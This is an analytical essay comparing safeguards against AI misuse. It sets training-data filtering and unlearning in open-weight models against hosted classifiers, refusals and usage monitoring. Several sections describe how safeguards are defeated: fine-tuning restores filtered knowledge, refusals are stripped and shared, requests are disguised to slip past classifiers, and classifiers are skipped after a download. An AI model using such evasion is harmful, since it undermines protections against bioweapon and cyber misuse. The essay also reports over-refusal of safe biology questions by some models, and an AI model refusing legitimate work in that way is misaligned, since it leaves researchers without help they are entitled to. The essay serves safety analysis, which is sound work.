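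Controls of this kind would work best on data that nobody has published yet. They would do much less to protect a language model whose developer filtered out virology papers that are already in journals and on people's hard drives. The developer also can't control what other people publish later, so the data needed to restore the knowledge may become easier to get after the model is released.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

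Filtering still compares well with the alternatives. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the best unlearning methods within dozens of training steps. Tamper-resistant training prepares a finished model for attacks by simulating them, but TAR, the best-known such method from 2024, did not hold up well. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparisons because it was expensive and delicate, and other teams had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent. Minor changes to an attack's settings could get past it.

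According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when outsiders attack, the best defences last only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step figure for filtering also comes from the team that built the filter, and that team expects stronger attacks to exist. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, have since disputed that the resistance comes from filtering at all. In short attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models, they could make the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse without changing what the filtered or the unfiltered model knew at the start. Their attacks lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they do not settle what happens over 10,000, but they are a good reason not to treat a step count as a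 fixed property of a safeguard.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies a great deal between experiments. For their largest model, Rathi and Radford found that undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, while undoing the filtering of individual tokens took 13 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, but it reported a more than tenfold advantage.

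Glarou and Jaggi found that adding gradient ascent to filtering increased the medical text needed to undo the protection about twentyfold, from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million. If medical papers are about as long as those in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, that is an increase from roughly 16 papers to 335. These totals are far below 305 million tokens partly because the test was easier. The altered model only had to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of a billion parameters, which itself had limited medical knowledge. On medical questions, the combined method kept some of its advantage over filtering even after a longer attack. But such ratios can be misleading. A developer who advertised a twentyfold improvement would tell the public very little about safety, because an attacker could download a few hundred papers in an afternoon.

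### The restored copy

The first person to restore the knowledge bears all four costs. Anyone who downloads the restored copy needs only a machine that can run the model, not virology papers or fine-tuning experience. If a restored copy cost $50,000 to make, nearly all of it for data, and 1,000 people then downloaded it for free, the cost would average $50 per user.

People already share altered models on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals between January 2024 and March 2026, all on Hugging Face, a site for publishing models. Other users had repackaged them an average of 2.4 times each, usually in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. Because the copies sit in separate accounts and on separate sites, they stay available when the original is taken down. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*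 (2025) had earlier counted 11,598 such models on the same site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, and downloads don't measure the number of users.

Most people who repackage models with their refusals removed did not alter any themselves. 10a Labs found that only 24 per cent of those who removed refusals also redistributed models, and that three accounts produced 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. A tool released in late 2025 reduced the work to a single command, and the number of new altered models then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

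These models had lost their refusals, and restoring missing knowledge is a different task. Removing refusals needs little or no data, and many people want it done for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction that a model would otherwise refuse to write. Far fewer want a model that knows advanced virology. Someone planning an attack would also have reason to keep a copy with restored knowledge private, since publishing it would attract attention. Restored copies of a filtered model would therefore probably be much rarer than uncensored models, and might appear much later.

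Only one group would have to restore the knowledge and publish the model for others to get it, and that group need not mean any harm. A vaccine laboratory could restore the model's knowledge of virology for its own research, with papers it already holds and staff who know which ones matter, and then post the modified model for colleagues elsewhere. Once others had copied it, neither the laboratory nor the original developer could withdraw the copies.

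## Hazards that do not depend on what the weights store

Someone who wants to misuse a filtered model may not need to restore the knowledge it lacks. A model that never learned virology can still use a virology paper the user gives it, and a capable enough model might infer part of what the filter removed. In cyber attacks, much of the danger comes from the model's programming skill, which developers work hard to improve. Removing knowledge can reduce only the part of a hazard that comes from stored knowledge, and that part varies a lot between biology, chemistry and cyber.

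### Papers in the prompt

*Deep Ignorance* tested how well models use supplied information with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be answerable by an expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw a passage containing the answer in the open-book version. With the passage, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

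Circuit breaking also acts on unwanted text that a user pastes into the prompt, which filtering cannot do. Filtered models with circuit breaking therefore resisted giving the right answer even when the prompt contained the abstract. They also resisted an attack that put sixteen solved questions in the prompt, and did so better than models with filtering alone.

However, anyone who downloads the model can easily train circuit breaking away, and filtering offers no protection against supplied text. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the open-book questions, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together. A year later, Casper and colleagues still described the problem as unaddressed.

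The open-book questions mostly tested reading, because the passage always contained the answer. A real project would involve finding the right papers, judging which to trust and combining them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at searching the web for answers in their field. They think the same may be true of language models, though as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. Missing knowledge could therefore still slow down a filtered model that has a search tool.

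An experiment with old text gives a rough idea of how much background knowledge matters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes language models trained only on text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. The models saw a few example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. They solved some problems, but far fewer than otherwise identical models trained on the modern web. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. One model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

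The examples made up for very little of the missing subject. But a filtered model is much better equipped to fill its gap than a model whose knowledge ends in 1930, because it lacks only one branch of biology and has learned most of the surrounding science.

The ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in a hosted model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. After an open release, anyone can connect the model to whatever papers they have, with no API monitoring of what they supply.

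### People who already have the documents

*Deep Ignorance* played down this weakness in a footnote. It argued that a model that finds hazardous text with a search tool probably adds little if a person could find the same text by using the tool directly.

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, who had led the research with Casper, conceded that this argument had been short-sighted. It dated from summer 2025, when O'Brien still thought of language models mainly as chatbots. By 2026, models could do much of the work themselves. O'Brien can program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. Similarly, someone who already has the relevant papers might gain a lot from an agent that reads them all, plans the work and analyses the results.

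O'Brien now worries that the paper made filtering look better than it should have, and that companies may treat it as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve. A robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject when someone supplies the material, and O'Brien thinks this needs new science rather than more of the known techniques.

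In the Evo 2 experiment, a coding agent did most of the difficult work, which supports O'Brien's point. But in both cases the agent already had knowledge of the field. A filtered model given a folder of virology papers would lack that background and might be much less useful.

Suppose someone who has the papers would succeed at a harmful project 2 per cent of the time alone, 6 per cent with a filtered agent and 8 per cent with a full-knowledge agent. The filtered agent would triple the person's chances, and removing the knowledge would prevent only a third of the risk that the full-knowledge agent adds. In effect, the footnote was written on the assumption that the figure for the filtered agent would be close to 2 per cent. O'Brien's experience is a good reason to doubt that, but we cannot tell from it how close the figure is to 8.

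### Working it out from general science

Some critics of filtering think that a misuser with a strong enough model would not even need to find hazardous documents to give it. Hazardous facts are connected to the rest of science, and a useful model has to learn general chemistry and biology and reason through long problems. A user could describe the wanted result in neutral terms, as an engineering problem, and the model could work towards it from first principles. The developer could prevent this only by removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, and customers want a model that has both. If the critics are right, filtering will work worst on the most capable models, where it matters most.

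*Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, argues instead that a model cannot generate information missing from its pretraining data unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This claim is too strong if it covers anything a model could infer, but it is more plausible for facts that scientists could learn only by experiment. A model may be able to infer from general biology which changes to a virus are worth studying, but not what each change does.

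Some apparent cases of reconstruction are probably leaks. Rathi and Radford recall that early language models sometimes seemed to have knowledge that was absent from their training data, such as basic French, and note that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove text written after 1930, yet their 13-billion-parameter model had knowledge of the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, which it is very unlikely to have deduced from older text. A developer who finds unexpected virology in a filtered model needs to know whether it leaked through the filter or the model reasoned its way to it, because a better filter can only prevent leaks.

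Protein models provide better evidence. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models predicted viral mutations better even when trained on filtered data, though they improved more slowly with size than models trained on unfiltered data. The filter in this comparison left in non-viral proteins closely related to the viral ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

How much carried over depended on the task. In the two largest model sizes, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of its fitness, roughly how well it still does its job. One possible reason is that the physics of folding is much the same in every protein, while fitness depends more on the particular virus. That would fit the general argument that a model can reconstruct what follows from common rules but has more trouble with what is specific to the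 missing subject.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological models, adds that people can sometimes extract excluded capabilities from a model's internal representations, so the model's ordinary predictions may understate what it can contribute.

The evidence is less direct for language models. Casper and colleagues cite research suggesting that these models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data, and they list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. They also conclude from earlier studies that filtering out a whole scientific domain gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. One possible explanation is that a model missing only a narrow topic can reconstruct it from the neighbouring knowledge it still has. A wider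 filter leaves less of that knowledge, but it also removes more that legitimate users want.

The clearest examples of models producing dangerous information that was not in their training data come from software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could not have memorised these flaws, because no training document described them.

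But the model had the programs' source code. It could guess at a flaw, run the program to check, and try again. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. A model reasoning about a virus cannot check its guesses this way, so someone would have to test them in a laboratory. Reconstruction is therefore a more immediate concern for software than for biology, though automated laboratories or accurate simulations could narrow the difference.

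### Why cyber skill is hard to remove

Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge about a software flaw. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark with 430 tasks drawn from vulnerable software, divides the work on each flaw into a security analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. In one flaw in the programming language PHP, poor error handling could make a program write data outside its allocated memory. The analysis explains the cause. The proof of concept makes PHP crash, which demonstrates the flaw but gives an attacker no further ability. An exploit uses the flaw to do something an attacker wants, such as run their own code on the machine.

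A defender needs the analysis of a bug to write a repair, and can use the crash to check that the repair works. An attacker can start from the same analysis and crash. Both also rely on knowing how programs use memory and what happens when they receive bad input, which anyone who writes reliable code has to understand. A filter that removed all of this information would have to discard bug reports, software patches and much everyday discussion among programmers.

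The recent jump in models' cyber skill suggests that removing only the specialist texts would not be enough. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," write Carlini and colleagues, who attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy that also made the model better at patching flaws. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find ways to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit by the next morning. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when told to and given network access.

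Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, suspects a more specific cause: reinforcement learning on cyber tasks, in which a model practises a task and the training strengthens whatever succeeds. Cyber tasks suit this method because they are varied and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic's staff are better placed than Millidge to know how they trained the model. Still, practice at general programming probably includes a lot of finding and fixing bugs, so the two explanations may overlap.

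GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, shows how much capability a developer can add after pretraining. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits for real flaws, but only from 77.2 to 84.5 on a test of finding known flaws. Z.AI calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had specifically trained the model to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that cyber skill emerges from general training, but stronger evidence that practice can increase it greatly without new pretraining.

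Both explanations are reasons not to rely on filtering in an open release. If cyber skill comes with programming skill, removing security papers will leave most of it in place. If it comes mainly from practice, the developer can leave out the cyber exercises, which may be more useful than filtering, but someone who downloads the weights could add the exercises later. That would take computing power and expertise, but the material is easy to find because old versions of programs with known flaws are public.

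Neither case shows what would happen with a model that had never been trained on security material, because GLM-5.3's base model was presumably trained on plenty of it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit offensive hacking, given how closely offence and defence are linked. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made this a practical question.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that removing training data may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simpler ones, such as offensive text. Cyber attacks do not fit this pattern well, because exploiting a flaw can be very complex, yet much of the knowledge involved is spread through material that developers want their models to learn. How well removal works may depend more on whether the hazardous knowledge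 is concentrated in documents that a developer is willing to leave out.

### Biology and chemistry

By that standard, virology is a much better candidate for removal. Facts about a particular virus usually come from experiments on that virus, they appear in a small share of documents, and most customers never need them.

Hazardous and legitimate virology still overlap. *Mark, Don't Erase* compared how a 14-billion-parameter model represented the WMDP-Bio questions and ordinary virology exam questions. In a two-dimensional map of the model's internal activity, 43 per cent of the ordinary questions fell within the region that contained 90 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions. A filter that catches most of the hazardous material will therefore probably remove a lot of legitimate virology too. That loss may be acceptable in a general-purpose model, but few developers would accept a similar loss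 in programming.

Causing harm with biology takes practical skill as well as facts. Someone would have to obtain, grow and handle the material, and people learn much of that skill by working in a laboratory. This limits how much any language model can contribute, filtered or not. But a model might also help by interpreting images or using software tools, abilities that *Deep Ignorance* mentions as possibly relevant to biological risk. Filtering out virology papers would not necessarily weaken either ability.

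A model's wrong answer can also contain useful information. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested a model that had been through the unlearning method RMU on the WMDP-Bio questions, without answer options. The model answered 8.4 per cent correctly, but in 13.8 per cent of its responses at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail, such as procedures or quantities. For the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the share was 38.7 per cent. Some of this detail may be knowledge that the unlearning had only hidden, some may be general laboratory practice, and some may be wrong in ways that would mislead a misuser, but the judges' verdicts do not distinguish between these.

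There is less evidence about chemistry. Chen and colleagues filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so their result does not show how well filtering works for chemistry alone. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that harmless and hazardous requests share technical language, such as reaction equations in chemistry, sequence notation in genetics and low-level commands in computing, and that a model therefore processes both in much the same way until its later layers. The paper is about unlearning, but a filter that looks for technical terms would face a similar problem.

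Chemistry also relies heavily on general rules about how substances react. A model has to learn these rules to be useful to any chemist, and they may let it reconstruct more hazardous knowledge than it could in virology. Someone would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that the model cannot provide. Chemistry therefore probably falls between virology and cyber, but this is a judgement rather than an experimental result.

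The table assumes that the weights are public and that a misuser can modify them.

| Source of the hazard | How far removal can reach it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised facts, such as details of particular viruses | A long way, until someone retrains the model on them | How hard it is to get good training data |
| Documents supplied in the prompt or by search | Hardly at all | How much missing background knowledge slows the model down |
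| Conclusions reasoned out from general science | Partly, and less where general rules apply | How much more a stronger reasoner could reconstruct |
| Chemical knowledge | Probably less far than in virology | Almost everything, since chemistry lacks tests of its own |
| Laboratory know-how | Written advice only, since hands-on skill is not in the weights | How well agents can guide someone through practical problems |
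| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Not far without weakening ordinary programming | How capable a model would be without security texts or cyber practice |

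## Classifiers that block dangerous answers

A monitored API can refuse, partly by using classifiers, to help with a virology paper that a user pastes into the prompt or a software exploit that the model is able to write. Removing knowledge from a model does little to prevent either kind of help. The classifiers judge the text itself, so it does not matter whether the dangerous information came from the weights, the prompt or a search.

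### From the request to the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic published in January 2025. The design starts from a list of plain-language rules, called a constitution, for what the system should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and the developer trains the classifiers on these examples, along with translations, paraphrases and disguised versions. To cover a new danger, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without changing the main model.

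The system can stop a dangerous exchange at several points. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. If it starts to answer, an output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the API cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier has to judge unfinished text because customers expect to see an answer as the model writes it.

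Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive, so Anthropic's newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, begins with a much cheaper check. A linear probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that the main model computes anyway while it writes. At each token, it calculates

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *a* is the list of the model's internal activations, and *w* and *b* are values set in training. A higher *z* means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The system averages *z* over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not stop an answer. If the average passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a classifier built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two:

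final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Escalation alone does not block an answer, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low and catch more. Anthropic ran the system for a month alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system marked 0.05 per cent for refusal.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its GPT models, with trained refusals, live classifiers and a search for misuse after the conversation ends. A classifier flag can also lead to a ban.

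### Why a download leaves them behind

All of these checks except the model's own refusal are separate steps in the developer's software. To produce text, a computer needs only the weights and a short program that predicts one token after another. Someone who downloads a model can use a program that never calls a classifier, even if the developer published one with the weights. They can also skip a probe. Although it works on the model's own activations, calculating *z* is an extra step, and the model writes the same text without it.

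The trained refusals do come with the weights, but fine-tuning easily removes them, and in open-weight models they are often weak to begin with. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 398 undisguised hazardous biology requests to 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model, refused 96.4 per cent. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent. Hosted models can also have low refusal rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are also hosted, refused roughly 9 to 12 per cent.

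### How hard they are to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting something as complex as a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which were wrong. Getting an occasional answer would therefore help them much less than a universal jailbreak would.

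In the first test, 405 invited participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused substantially more harmless requests than later versions. In automated tests, a more practical version refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

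Attackers later got around the design by disguising requests and answers so that each looked harmless when the classifiers examined it separately. Cunningham and colleagues responded with one classifier that examines the answer together with the request, and then reduced the computation this required. The table compares four systems. In it, a serious weakness means an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

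| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing, compared with the first row | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Answer checked together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| The same, with a small classifier screening first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe screening first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

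The saving in computing is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because the newest system faced the fewest attempts. If it were no better than the system in the first row, we would expect about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the system in the third row, that chance would be about half. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. The newest system is probably harder to beat than the original design, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it is harder to beat than its immediate predecessor.

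In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness in the newest system. It took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. That is a lot of effort for one person, but less for a professional team. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, although Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

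Disguising a question to get past a classifier can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of disguise on ordinary graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a disguise, 49 per cent with one disguise and 32.3 per cent with the other. A jailbroken API may therefore be less useful to someone with harmful aims than the same model running without safeguards, though better disguises could reduce the loss of accuracy.

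Models also answer some hazardous requests that are not disguised. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous topic, which they do not name, on which most of the 52 models answered every question. It accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the requests that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. All four came from Anthropic, which had presumably not recognised the topic as something to block. Developers can make the same mistake when they choose what to filter from the training data.

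Progress has not been steady either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from the company's own set of attacks and don't show how long a skilled person would need to find a new one. In November 2026, its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' system card, reports that OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse after noticing the decline. By then OpenAI had rated both models as highly capable in biology and chemistry and placed them in its top category, Critical, for cyber.

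Anthropic does not think its own classifiers are good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. The essay describes them as "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A classifier that misses the same share of dangerous requests lets through more harm when the model behind it can give better answers. So a January 2026 test result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not show that a similar system would be adequate for a much stronger model.

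The pause also shows how much a commercial API can depend on this one layer. Anthropic can wait for better classifiers and then release the same model. An open-weight developer would have to wait for a better way to remove hazardous knowledge, and might have to train the model again.

### One model with its safeguards on and off

Most comparisons of safeguards involve different models, so it is hard to separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of what the models know. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed BioTIER, tested versions of it with the same underlying model but different safeguards. SecureBio published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* on 2 December 2026.

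In the most informative test, the model was asked to help evade the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. It refused every request with the public product's full safeguards in place, but refused none and scored 69.8 per cent on the task when all biological safeguards were removed.

SecureBio also tested the model with its biology classifiers off but its trained refusals supposedly in place. An early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still have taught a user something transferable. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

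In the early version, then, nearly all the protection on this task came from the classifiers. Nobody using the product would have noticed, because every version with full safeguards refused 100 per cent of the requests. One layer of safeguards can hide another's failure in this way, and an outside evaluator found this one only because it had permission to switch a layer off.

The test also shows roughly what would happen if OpenAI published the weights. Anyone who downloaded the model would start with the version that has no classifiers, and could fine-tune it to get close to the version that has no safeguards. Excluding questions it refused, the model without classifiers scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which the expert baseline is 21.6 per cent.

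The refusal rates come from a single benchmark, and a perfect score on it does not rule out a request disguised well enough to succeed. SecureBio warns that a jailbreak could bypass the classifiers, so it wants the model to refuse as well.

### Blocked biology

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so the rate for biology requests could be much higher. If 1 per cent of requests concerned laboratory biology and all the refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5 per cent of those requests. A researcher who asked twenty such questions a day would have about one refused.

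BioTIER measures more directly how often models refuse safe questions. It includes 144 prompts that a model should answer, covering ordinary biology and safe questions about risky subjects. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most hazardous requests, answered only 76.3 per cent of the safe ones. The safe prompts it refused were mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones, so the figure exaggerates how often it would turn away a typical biologist, though it may be about right for a virologist.

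Newer models can be even stricter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the safe prompts on 29 October 2026. A week later it answered 56.7 per cent, while still refusing about 99 per cent of the hazardous ones. Anthropic had evidently been blocking a lot of harmless biology without gaining much safety on this test, and even after the change the model refused more than two in five safe prompts.

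Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who work with microbial genomes, describe the effect on ordinary work in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). They asked several models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, a step that helps laboratories sequence the microbes in it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered for between 4 and 99 cents each, and Quick, an expert on the method, gave their reports 60 to 85 per cent. The older Opus 5 got 75 per cent. This was one question with one judge, but such refusals give laboratories a reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

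Someone seeking dangerous answers can also switch models. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests. Marshall and colleagues checked whether a model gave the kind of information requested, not whether the information was correct, so the result does not show that DeepSeek-V3.1 could replace a leading model.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A host can block less legitimate biology by applying different rules to different customers. BioTIER sorts its prompts into categories suited to this approach. The most dangerous category is very narrow and includes how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues want developers to leave this material out of the training data and train their models to refuse to discuss it. A middle category covers research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses. They think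 verified scientists should be able to ask about this research, and that everyone should get answers on the rest of biology.

Developers already offer something like this. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Claude Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's public model Fable 5 without the strict biology safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards for a model intended for life-science research. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it assesses as higher-risk.

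Exempting vetted users is risky because one of them may be dishonest or lose control of an account. SecureBio's report notes that developers can turn classifiers off for trusted users, which leaves the model's own refusals as the remaining safeguard during the conversation. But if the model refuses everything in the middle category, a verified virologist will still get no answer. The developer has to relax both the classifier and the model's refusals for that customer, while keeping both strict on the narrow category that few researchers need.

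A developer can't make such an exception in an open release, because it has to decide once, for everyone, whether the weights will contain the middle category. If it leaves that material in, anyone who wants to misuse it can download it. If it takes the material out, a vaccine researcher has to retrain the model to restore the missing knowledge. A developer that removes only the narrow category mostly avoids this problem, but gives up the protection that a hosted model's classifiers provide against misuse of the middle category.

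### What removal can replace

Of the five layers that hosting provides, knowledge removal most directly replaces classifiers, because both limit the answers a user can get. The other four (logs, bans, patches and withdrawal) are ways of finding and dealing with misuse, which knowledge removal does not do.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can do more of the classifiers' job for some hazards than for others. For specialised facts about viruses, removal may do part of the job better, because someone who tricks a well-filtered model into answering gets much less than someone who tricks a model with full knowledge. That advantage lasts until someone retrains the filtered model. Removal mostly cannot prevent answers that draw on documents users supply or conclusions the model can work out from general science, but a classifier can still block them.

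Cybersecurity is the clearest case where removing hazardous knowledge cannot replace classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in with their cyber safeguards disabled, though the Institute cautions that this is not how they would perform in public use. Removing most of that skill would also weaken ordinary programming, so a developer that released the weights of a model this capable would have nothing comparable to replace the classifiers.

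Classifiers and training-data filters also make different mistakes. When a classifier wrongly blocks a question, the user sees a refusal and can rephrase it, complain or try another model. When a filter has wrongly removed a subject, the user may get a poor answer with no warning that anything is missing. One hazardous document that a filter misses may teach the model very little, but a user who gets one disguised request past a classifier can draw on everything the model learned about the subject, though the disguise may make the answer worse.

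Classifiers are far easier to adjust. Anthropic let Opus 5.5 answer many more safe questions within a week. Marshall and colleagues found that the share of hazardous requests refused by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5 per cent to 73.5 per cent within weeks, almost entirely because of new blocks at the API, which had little effect on safe requests. But a host can also loosen its classifiers, and customers may not notice. SecureBio found that the share refused by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5 per cent to about 80 per cent in roughly a month, again because of changes at the API. Removing hazardous knowledge has the advantage that a developer cannot quietly weaken the protection in a model people have already downloaded. But the developer cannot strengthen it either, so it has to choose what to filter out before it knows which omissions will matter.

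## Usage monitoring and account bans

A classifier checks one exchange at a time, so it can miss a harmful project that someone has split into ordinary-looking requests. Usage monitoring can link those requests, often across several accounts, and identify who is behind them, so the developer can report them to the authorities. The developer also learns over time what kinds of misuse people attempt.

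Testing before release cannot provide that last kind of knowledge. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such tests mostly take place in controlled conditions, which do not capture how people use a system in practice. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, and finds that monitoring still lacks settled methods and even common terms. There is therefore no industry standard, but Anthropic has published a lot about its own process.

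### From a log to a ban

Monitoring starts with records of what customers ask, what the model answers, and account details such as email and internet addresses. An account may then draw attention through a request that a classifier blocks, a sign of irregular use (such as many accounts connecting through the same proxy), or a tip from outside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led the company to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

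Investigators next look at the flagged requests in context and search for linked accounts, so they can connect requests that look harmless separately. In one case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain restricted goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers are normal office work, and only the whole sequence showed an attempt to get around European export controls.

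Investigators also have to decide which accounts matter most. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe a score from 0 to 100 that Anthropic uses for cyber misuse:

risk score = threat profile of the actor + contribution of the model + observed or potential impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. An inexperienced user who accidentally produced a self-spreading attack program would score zero because there was no harmful intent, even though the program would be dangerous. Adding the factors instead gives such a case a score above zero, but that score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

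If the investigators conclude that an account has broken the rules, Anthropic closes it, along with any others it can link to the same person or organisation. It may also warn victims, other AI companies and the authorities. Anthropic then uses the findings to build new classifiers and detection rules.

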